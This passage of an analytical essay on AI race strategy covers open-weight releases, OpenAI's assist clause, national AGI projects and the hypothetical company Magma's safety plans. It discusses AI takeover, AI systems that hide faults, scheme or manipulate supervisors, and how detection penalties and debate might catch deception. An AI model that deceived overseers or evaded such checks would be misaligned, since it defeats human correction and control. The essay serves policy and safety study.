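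A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' strength gains little by cutting its precautions. Doing so would probably not change who wins, and it would make the team's AI more dangerous in every case where the team would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has more to gain. However, when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's strength can be safer than teams that know only their own.

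These results apply to news of how far each team has got, even when it doesn't help anyone build anything, so they count against Kokotajlo's proposal that companies publish what their latest systems can do. But complete ignorance is unrealistic in 2026, when independent groups test and rank every major AI system. Companies can at most hide their unreleased systems, and in the model, hiding private knowledge sometimes raises the risk.

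### What the model leaves out

The percentages are not forecasts, because D has no unit, so nobody can say whether a four-month lead corresponds to 0.2 or 0.02. Armstrong and colleagues list other simplifications: all the teams are equally hostile to one another, they have either exact information or none, and they go straight to the final outcome without reacting to one another over time.

Another assumption of the model is that every precaution slows a team down. In the online discussion *ai arms race*, one reader objected that developers may have to make AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. This is true of faults that customers notice, but less so of the failures that worry Kokotajlo most, in which a system hides the fault.

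The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that could enforce a minimum level of safety would stop the runner-up from winning by cutting its precautions further, so the leader could be safer too.

The model also assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are. In practice, Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much safety work is enough, and an overconfident company could take a huge risk without realising it. In the model, the race ends when the first AI succeeds, but a second or third developer could still cause a disaster if the winner cannot or will not stop the others. Despite these simplifications, a leader with close and hostile rivals plausibly has less room for caution.

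### Who still publishes

The leading American companies no longer publish the weights of their best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, such as Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM series.

Some American companies publish their models' weights. Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model with open weights on 1 December, saying that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them to their own data. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights during the summer, while politicians in Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

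Most companies that call their models open release the weights but withhold at least part of the methods used to build them. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. By contrast, a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

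It is unclear whether the gap is closing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that it narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. But in Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95.

Mozilla compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation is doubtful because followers can copy what the leader has already shown to work, an advantage they lose as they catch up.

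The gap between open-weight and closed models is often longer in hacking, where it matters most for misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that the newer GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months on different tests.

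### The best case for sharing

Open weights make it harder for one company to control access to AI. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an essay on which parts of AI research should be open, calls the fear of concentrated power over AGI justified. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, compares the danger to one company's earlier attempt to control access to the web. Mozilla also describes uses that a dominant company might neglect, such as speech software for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants without an internet connection.

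Open models are already a commercial threat. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic over $65 billion in annualised revenue. If customers can switch to a cheaper model and run it themselves, a leading company has less power to set its terms.

Sharing could also improve safety research. Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because a weak system soon disappoints them while a dangerous one may seem to work. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' optimism. Some outside research, including work by AISI's staff, requires access to the weights. But a developer can give researchers supervised access, so this is a weaker reason to release the weights to everyone.

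Finally, open weights help people who defend computer systems. Defenders can run a model privately without sending sensitive code to its developer, and the developer can't withdraw it. This would matter most to defenders whom a company left out of a limited release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that open models help balance attack and defence.

He had earlier gone further and claimed that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of serious software flaws, followed. At the end of that month he largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for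 a costly change in how the industry works.

### Misuse and the lack of a way back

Attackers can use the same models. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox, which has more than 200 million users. Browser developers may publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. The model used such fixes to produce working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. As Lambert notes, a criminal would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. But the test shows that defenders now have less time to deliver a fix after publishing its code.

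A company that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these options for good. The safeguards built into recent open-weight models barely hindered AISI when it tested them.

Even a government can do little about model weights that are already public. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) carries a Reuters report that officials were considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. The plan would discourage use by companies such as Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on an Alibaba model, but it would not affect a criminal with a downloaded copy.

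Almost all experience with open weights so far comes from models that trail the frontier. When GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had already spent months using stronger closed models to find and fix flaws. If the first developer of human-level AI published its weights immediately, defenders would not have that time to prepare. The limited harm from today's open models is therefore weak evidence that immediate publication would be safe, and Lambert's claim about a leak in April has the same weakness.

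The first developer could keep the weights secret for a few months and publish them once defenders had prepared. Until then it could still change its mind, which would be harder after publication. But the delay would protect the public only until a rival published a similar model, which on Raschka's figures could happen about three months later. The developer would give up little by waiting in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it could become overwhelmingly powerful before the promised publication date.

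Meanwhile, the developer could publish its safety methods and its plans, and give outside researchers supervised access, as Kokotajlo proposes. This would provide much of the scrutiny that Bostrom wants from openness, but it would not stop the developer from keeping its power. Publishing the weights would do more to prevent a monopoly, but the developer would need to be very confident that the system is aligned. If it later discovered a hidden fault, it could repair or shut down its own copies but not anyone else's.

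## Joining forces with a rival or a government project

A developer can also give its work to just one trusted partner. This keeps the weights away from criminals and removes a competitor from the race. OpenAI promised in 2018 to do this with a rival, and some American strategists want the leading companies to do it with the US government.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI promised in its charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It wrote that it feared a late race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically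 valuable work, which is close to human-level AI.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how merging with a rival could help. In that model, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the runner-up is 0.1 behind the leader, and the third team is 0.4 behind. The leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the runner-up joins the leader, the leader has to stay ahead of only the third team, so its safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The runner-up's researchers and chips could then lengthen the lead further.

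The runner-up's withdrawal helps much less if several rivals are close behind. If the third team is 0.12 behind the leader, the withdrawal raises safety only from 0.2 to 0.24. With Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another, one company's withdrawal would still leave a race between the other two. The clause also applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it would not slow OpenAI down if OpenAI were first.

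The charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, so the decision falls to OpenAI, which would have to give up its own ambitions if it said yes. Even companies that both claim to be careful can disagree about values. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the Trump administration unfettered use of its AI for the military. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Each could cite this as evidence that the other did not share its values.

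It is no easier to judge how close a rival is to AGI, because the best evidence is the rival's unreleased systems, which OpenAI can't examine. When companies are almost level, several may have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could then argue that no rival was close to building it first, and keep competing.

An investor could also prevent a developer from keeping the promise. According to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, Amodei, then at OpenAI, had argued for the clause and made it his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. It is unclear whether the veto still exists.

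### Whether the promise still stands

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles that omits the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before going further. This passage doesn't specify what would trigger the collaboration or oblige OpenAI to give way to anyone, and Desmarais concluded that the company would no longer step aside. The promise would also concentrate the most advanced work in one project, while Altman now wants to put general AI in as many hands as possible.

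But OpenAI did not withdraw the charter, which was still on its website in late June. The charter had also gained some legal force in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the original nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general agreed not to object on several conditions, including that the new company use the charter's principles to carry out its mission.

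So the clause still formally stands, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company would do about it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stricter oversight of the restructured company, asked OpenAI in September to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and to describe its preparations. The campaign had earlier listed the clause among the safeguards that survived the restructuring. The restructuring did remove another safeguard, the cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had presented alongside the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

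Enforcement may depend on whether OpenAI classifies joining a rival as a safety and security issue or as commercial strategy. Under its agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, so they would have to ignore the cost to shareholders. They would not have to ignore it when deciding commercial strategy. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of "safety and security".

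The nonprofit can remove directors who refuse to honour the charter. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements, notes that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board. The two exceptions are Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, and Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee. The committee can halt the release of a model, and Kolter has testified that it formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. Ordering the company to give up the race would be a far larger step than delaying a release, especially as the company reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner.

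OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest to merging with a rival in November 2023, after its board had fired Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that Anthropic was at first excited about joining forces (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). The talks soon collapsed because of what Sutskever called "practical obstacles", which the Marketing AI Institute thinks probably arose from the two companies' complex agreements with investors. The talks were a response to a leadership crisis, and there is no sign that the board thought Anthropic was about to build AGI, but a merger under the clause would involve the same investors.

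### The case for one national project

A government could overcome some of these obstacles by bringing all the leading companies into one project. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will do this by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the companies might form a joint venture with the government or work for it under contract as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, but he doesn't expect it to nationalise them outright. A few hundred leading researchers might move to a secure site.

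He argues first that private companies cannot protect their weights and research secrets from Chinese intelligence. He thinks only a government can provide the vetting, guarded buildings and isolated networks needed to protect them.

A merged project would also have a longer lead. A company three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one can pause for three months on its own, or for nine if all the American companies merge. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large enough lead to spend some of it on alignment when progress is fastest. However, a law that made every American company slow down together would provide the same nine months without a merger.

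His third argument is that decisions about superintelligence should go through an elected government's chain of command rather than rest with a chief executive, because he expects it to be the most powerful weapon ever built. Democracies have spent centuries developing checks on the people who control armies, while a company's board can be replaced in a weekend. He would also bring in close allies through an agreement like the secret one that pooled British and American work on the atomic bomb, and offer the peaceful benefits to a wider group of countries.

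### The case against it

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively opposed combining Western AGI projects into one in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The group agrees that a merger would end the race between Western companies. But China might respond to an American government project by speeding up its own, so the overall effect on racing is uncertain.

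Forethought is also unsure whether a merger would improve security. One project would be easier to guard than several and would get more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target. Since only a handful of companies are near the frontier, the government could help each of them improve its security without merging them.

Its main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Customers, other countries and the rest of the government could not turn to a competitor if the project refused them access or abused its position. The few people in charge would also have sole access to the project's AI, which is the situation where an AI-enabled coup is easiest. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument about authority, because the checks he relies on depend partly on people whom loyal AI systems could replace.

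A national project could have stronger safeguards than a private company, such as judges, inspectors and legislators with access to its logs. But the government would have to design these before the project had a powerful system, because the project's leaders could resist them afterwards. A hurried merger during a crisis would be a very bad way to start, because it would leave little time to design them.

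### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to build AGI would defeat its own purpose, because the beliefs that make a state want to race should also lead it to expect racing to end badly.

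1. Superintelligence would give the first state to control it a decisive strategic advantage. If it offered less than this, coming second would be tolerable and there would be little need for a crash programme.
2. Other governments can see this too. To them, an American project that was about to succeed would be a threat to their survival. They would have a strong reason to stop it in time, by sabotage or even by war.
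3. To finish before they act, the United States would have to hurry, which leaves less time for work on control. But a system that could defeat any army could also defeat its own developers if they lost control of it.
4. If they kept control, whoever directed the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and voters as over China. A race to defend democracy could therefore end it at home.

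A more powerful system gives a state more to gain by winning the race, but it also makes each of these dangers worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a racing state has an 80% chance of avoiding war, an 80% chance of then keeping control of the system and an 80% chance of then preserving its democracy. Its chance of avoiding all three dangers is 0.8³, or about 51%, and it could still lose the race.

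Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a "trust dilemma", in which each side would most like both to hold back and races only because it fears the other will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above two-thirds. Inspections that raised each side's confidence that the other will hold back from 50% to 80% would make holding back the better choice for both. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at any value of p, and inspections would have to come with penalties.

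Katzke and Futerman's argument is a reason to seek an agreement with China that both sides can verify before starting a national project, but it doesn't show that the United States should stop on its own. With these payoffs, a state that is sure its rival will race should race too, and Aschenbrenner believes that China will. Katzke and Futerman can reply that openly declaring an American race would make China more certain to race.

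The second step may not hold if takeoff is fast. A rival can't stop a project that it doesn't know about or that finishes within weeks, so a state with a long lead and good secrecy might avoid the threat of war. The third and fourth steps would still apply, and a fast takeoff would make the third worse. The trap also applies less to people who expect superintelligence to bring great wealth but no military dominance, because they can favour a race for commercial reasons without giving rivals cause to attack.

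The United States could also run a government project without racing. A government that controlled all of its country's frontier development could order a pause, and inspectors would have fewer sites to check than if several companies worked separately. The danger comes from trying to win the race, which a government could do just as well without a national project, by paying private companies to hurry.

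### A joint venture modelled on Intelsat

A multinational project would cause less fear than an American one. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes copying the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but in 1964 it founded Intelsat with a group of mostly Western countries, which shared the costs and the use of the satellites.

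Votes depended on how much each member invested. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with 61% of the shares. It could block any decision but needed some support from other members to pass important ones. The members started work under an interim agreement and left the most difficult questions for later. Their first satellite was in orbit by 1965. The permanent agreement, which capped any member's votes at 40%, took effect only in 1973.

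This structure could appeal to an American government that would never accept one vote per country. The United States would keep the largest say. Allies could contribute money and parts of the chip supply chain, such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory, in return for access and some influence. If the project's leaders tried to use it against their own citizens, the allies could also object, so Forethought's worry about concentrated power would be less serious than with a purely national project.

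Intelsat started quickly under an interim agreement that gave the United States most of the votes. It would be harder to start an AI venture this way safely. Intelsat's members could spend years arguing about votes because a telephone satellite did not become more powerful in the meantime. In a fast takeoff, the most important decisions might come while the United States still had most of the votes. If the data centres were on American soil, the US government could also seize them, and the other members' votes would then matter little. The venture would need some physical protection against this, such as data centres in several countries or model weights that no member could unlock alone.

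Rivals might refuse to join. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own network, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. Two satellite networks could safely coexist, but two blocs racing to build superintelligence would be back in the Manhattan Trap. China joined Intelsat in 1977, after the network had been running for more than a decade. If takeoff is fast, a Western AI venture can't wait that long for China to join.

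### What the US government has done

By late 2026 the government had taken a closer interest in AI but had not merged the leading AI companies. In November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission connects the department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research. The leading companies still build their own frontier models.

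On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect the public's interests. It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Clayton leads it and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that can challenge mergers. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

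The task force is not a national project in Aschenbrenner's sense. It brings together the officials who might one day oversee one, but Trump gave it no models, data centres or researchers. A few days earlier, he had said that the heads of the AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which, according to the Associated Press, the industry would effectively police itself. That leaves decisions about training and deployment with the companies.

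The government can pressure AI companies. After Anthropic refused the military's terms, the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its models. OpenAI's contract with the Department of War resembles the loosest arrangement Aschenbrenner imagined, in which companies work for the state as defence contractors do. But OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google, so the contract provides neither the longer lead nor the single chain of command he wanted.

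If a company built human-level AI now and wanted to hand it over, no American government project would be ready to receive it. The company would have to negotiate with the White House over who could use the system, for what purposes, and who could stop them. It would have more leverage to get safeguards if it settled these terms beforehand, while the government still needed its help to build the system.

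## Spending a lead on safety research: plans for a careful company

A company with no partner it trusts and no government project to join can use its lead time to make its system safe. Several writers have planned how an imaginary company, Magma, could do this. Magma is at or near the front of the field and cares more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning.

### Racing through a minefield

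In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, supposes that a hypothetical company, Magma, has good reason to think it can build "transformative" (roughly human-level) AI within a year. He gives Magma a fairly comfortable lead of six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. He also wrote companion essays on how Magma should use such a system.

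Karnofsky compares Magma's position to a race through a minefield. Every runner wants to be in front, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine big enough to endanger them all. Magma's own system might be misaligned and take over, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma holds back, a less careful company might deploy a misaligned system, which he calls inaction risk.

In principle, Magma should deploy its system if that is less dangerous than waiting. Suppose other developers have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if Magma does nothing, and Magma's system has a 5% chance of causing one. If the system halves the danger from others, deploying it cuts the total risk from 30% to about 19%. If it reduces that danger by only a tenth, the total rises to about 31%. So even a fairly safe system is worth deploying only if it also protects people enough from other developers' systems.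 Karnofsky adds that Magma may be biased towards thinking its own system is the safer one.

Until Magma has a system that is both powerful and reliably aligned, it concentrates on alignment and on protecting its model weights from theft. It also looks for deals with competitors, such as mergers or shares in one another's companies, so that each has less to lose if another finishes first. It publishes evidence of danger, such as demonstrations of AI systems manipulating their supervisors. Magma can share findings with everyone if they mainly improve safety, but if they would also speed up careless developers, it should share them only with careful ones. Many findings have both effects, so Magma has to judge them case by case.

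Once Magma has an aligned system, it uses that system to protect the world from other developers' AI. The system finds and fixes security flaws, looks for signs of rogue AI, and helps inspectors check what other developers are training. It also does safety research, both to align stronger successors and to find methods cheap enough for less careful companies to adopt. Karnofsky would like an international agency to monitor AI projects throughout and push to shut down dangerous ones. The agency could be a nonprofit that companies voluntarily give access to, or a body backed by a treaty.

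If all this works, misaligned AI eventually stops being a serious threat, and the main danger is people misusing aligned systems. Karnofsky gives several reasons why it might not work. Safety methods that suit one generation of AI may fail on the next. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times their resources. Careless developers may also pull ahead. In these cases, he thinks governments might have to suppress dangerous projects, by military threats if necessary. As a last resort, Magma might deploy a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe because everyone else's was even riskier. This is close to Yudkowsky's pivotal act, although Karnofsky would turn to governments first.

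Karnofsky doesn't expect ordinary commercial incentives to produce this much caution. One reader disagreed, pointing out that Uber's self-driving division never recovered after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. The example shows that companies suffer for faults that cause visible accidents, but it is weaker evidence about a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting it.

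### Magma's chances

In a follow-up to Karnofsky's work, Eli Lifland and a co-author estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Lifland put it at 25% and his co-author at 56%. They thought a few months of further study might move Lifland's figure to anywhere from 10% to 50%, and his co-author's to anywhere from 42% to 78%.

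Lifland reached his figure by adding up four ways in which Magma might learn to give an AI human values:

- a conceptual breakthrough that nobody foresees (10%)
- something like a mathematical theory of how agents work (5%)
- a rough practical method that turns out to work completely (5%)
- tools that find a system's internal representation of human values and make the system pursue them (5%)

He expected all the most promising routes to need a lot of help from AI. His co-author thought there was a 10–60% chance that AI would do what its users intended without months of special work. If it didn't, the co-author gave Magma a 50–90% chance of fixing the problem with advanced AI assistants and a 10% chance without them. At the midpoints of these ranges, Magma's overall chance of success is about 80% with the assistants and about 42% without them.

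They also estimated the effect of doubling the effort that goes into reducing AI risk by asking what would happen if half the talent in the field disappeared, since a loss is easier to imagine than a gain. Lifland thought the chance of success would fall by a relative 3%, from 25% to a little over 24%. His co-author estimated a relative fall of 0.4%, or less than a quarter of a percentage point. Lifland thought the effect would be small because success depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody can change. However, these figures are about the number of people working on the problem, and a company with a lead can do things that more researchers can't, such as stopping its own training for several months.

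Lifland and his co-author doubted two of the methods Magma might use to check its AI. Karnofsky had suggested that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could deter it, especially with heavy penalties for the kinds that are hardest to detect. Suppose an AI gains one point for work that its supervisors approve and loses 19 for work that they judge deceptive. If they catch 5% of its deceptions, deceiving them earns it nothing on average. But if they also wrongly condemn 5% of its honest work, that work also earns nothing on average. The penalty is useful only if false alarms are much rarer than that. At 1%, honest work would earn 0.8 points on average.

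The other method is to have two AIs argue opposite sides of a question while a human judges. Lifland and his co-author saw little reason to think such debates reliably favour the truth, since human debates don't. They cited research in which dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

They also proposed that AI companies agree to deploy whichever system was most aligned, no matter who had built it. In their toy model, a careful company's system scores between 0.5 and 1.5 for alignment, and a less careful rival's between 0.25 and 1.25. The careful company then runs a test that halves the uncertainty about its own system, and has a 30% chance of finding that the rival's untested system has the higher expected alignment. The agreement would also bind the leader, unlike OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival, which applied only if the rival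 was ahead.

### Clymer's plan

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer gives Magma less time. He places the company within a few months of the front of the field in early 2025. He assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI could follow within another year. In his plan, Magma's only goal is to minimise the chance that AI systems, or people using them, overthrow democratic governments. He accepts that the company may have to do dangerous things to achieve this.

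Clymer advises Magma to advance as fast as it can until AI makes software research about three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems. Until then, safety work should slow the company by no more than about 5%. Most of that work should prepare for later systems, because he thinks current ones are too weak to pose much risk of a takeover.

He gives priority to preparations that take a long time and that other developers can use. Magma should publicise the risks, including any evidence that its own systems are misaligned. It should develop tests and monitoring that let people get reliable safety research from AI. It should also start work on security good enough to keep out the most capable states, because some measures, such as protective features built into chips, take years to develop.

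Once AI has tripled the speed of software research, Magma has to choose one of three outcomes.

- **A coordinated pause.** The leading developers stop together for more than about four months. Clymer would always choose this if it looked achievable.
- **Handing research over to AI.** If a pause is unlikely but Magma can keep up with its rivals, it builds AI researchers to replace its human ones. They must be at least as trustworthy as the human developers and the institutions that hold them to account, and at least as good at anticipating the effects of their work.
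- **Self-destruction.** If a rival is about to leave Magma decisively behind, Magma gives up its frontier work and spends what it has on safety research and advocacy.

A company six months behind a reckless leader might have only a few months to influence it. Giving up the race would free the company's chips and staff for safety research. It would also make the company's warnings more credible, because nobody could accuse it of trying to slow the leader down in order to catch up.

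Clymer recommends self-destruction to companies that are falling behind, but people pay most attention to leaders. One reader thought OpenAI was in the lead and guessed that, if it stopped because its AI had done something extremely dangerous, there was a 15% chance that other important players would listen. The same reader expected them to ignore Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek if they did the same. Even if nobody heeded the warning, the leader might still use Magma's safety research.

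### Should a careful company race first?

Clymer's case for racing depends on racing doing little harm early on. Weak systems can't take over, and in 2025 he saw little sign that other companies would slow down if Magma did. Racing would also bring Magma money, chips, influence, better demonstrations of the risks and more capable AI for safety research. He expects racing to become more harmful and less useful as AI improves, so at some point Magma should probably slow down.

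Many people who worry about AI risk reject this. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky lists successful but careful AI projects as one of four main ways to reduce the risk, but concedes that the idea is highly controversial and that his readers often assume such projects do more harm than good. One reason is that a careful company at the front makes everyone else go faster, as Amodei has acknowledged. Clymer counts competitive pressure as a drawback of racing. But even if rivals would ignore Magma if it slowed down, they might still respond if it sped up, because each advance shows them what is possible and helps them raise money.

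Magma also has to recognize when to stop racing. Clymer admits that his threefold threshold is fairly arbitrary, and guesses that it would correspond to overall AI progress being perhaps only 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's pace of development has reportedly doubled in a year. If AI assistance was the main cause, Anthropic may already have passed the point at which Clymer would start to consider slowing down, but it may not have if the cause was more chips and staff. Outsiders can't easily tell which it was, and Anthropic has a financial reason to prefer the second explanation.

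Even if Magma notices in time, it may not want to stop, because by then it will have investors and employees who joined a company that was winning. Clymer correctly points out that a company among the leaders can always give up the race later, but Magma's executives could use the same argument every month to put off stopping. His suggestion that developers agree in advance on what would trigger a slowdown is therefore essential to the plan. A legal waiting period of the kind Amodei wants would be stronger still, since Magma could not choose to waive it.

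The best argument for racing is that safety research may be much faster later. Clymer gives the example of AI making it ten times as fast for eight months, which would provide more than six years' worth of progress. But the same AI may speed up Magma's rivals, and if they move r times as fast, a lead of L months allows a pause of only L/r months. If safety research goes s times as fast during the pause, Magma gets

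L × s / r

months' worth of research at the old speed.

| Lead (L) | Rivals' speed (r) | Speed of safety research (s) | Research done during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 1 | 6 months' worth |
| 6 months | 3 | 10 | 20 months' worth |
| 6 months | 3 | 3 | 6 months' worth |
| 6 months | 3 | 1.5 | 3 months' worth |

With the same lead and all else equal, a late pause beats an early one only if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up Magma's rivals. Even if it speeds up both equally, waiting might be worthwhile because researchers can learn more from studying systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and because Magma may have lengthened its lead by keeping its best AI to itself. But if Magma's own racing has brought the dangerous period forward, it will have less time to prepare.

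### How much time is available

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they require and how much time they provide. Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
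| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, by spending its lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team in a company that is mostly unconcerned | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. In Plan D, a small team must use its limited share of the company's computing power for the most urgent precautions. In Plan E, people who care about safety are better off trying to build political will. He concludes that most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

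Karnofsky's Magma has a lead of six months to two years, which puts it between Plans B and C. But he assumes this lead, while in Plan B the government has to secure one. Clymer's Magma is in Plan C if it is ahead. If it has fallen behind, it doesn't fit the table, because it is willing to make sacrifices for safety but has no lead to use. Its best hope may be to supply research to a small Plan D team at the leading company.

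By Amodei's estimate of the leads in 2026, a single American company would be towards the bottom of Plan C's range. It could reach the top only if the other American companies slowed down too.

### Burning the lead

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), Greenblatt, Lifland, Kokotajlo and three colleagues describe what might happen under Plan C, one alternative to the verified US-China slowdown they recommend. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) retells the story.

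An American president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to AI companies, China and other governments. China insists on inspecting American data centres to check that the United States is complying with a deal, but the United States refuses. The leading American company, which is about to automate AI research fully, reluctantly pauses. Its competitors soon catch up and China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and they go back to using AI to build better AI.

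The authors call this better than an all-out race but still a bad plan. They think a few months are too short for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work. Kokotajlo described a last-minute pause by the leading developer in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, his group's earlier scenario. In an interview with Rodriguez, he called that ending a "terrifying path" and said it was not one to aim for. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the slowdown that his group recommends would instead allow a decade to solve alignment cautiously.

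A roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, explains how a company should use up its lead on safety research if it has no better option. Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead and that its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of a takeover.

1. The company prepares until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive. Its systems are not yet a major threat, or much help with safety.
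2. It keeps advancing, but now has to guard against "scheming", in which an AI deliberately hides its misaligned goals. It also gets as much safety research as it can from its systems.
3. It pauses once its AI would be capable enough, if aligned, to take over both AI research and safety research. It spends most of its lead testing the system's alignment and improving its safety work.
4. It hands over to the AI, which from then on builds its own successors and makes the strategic decisions.

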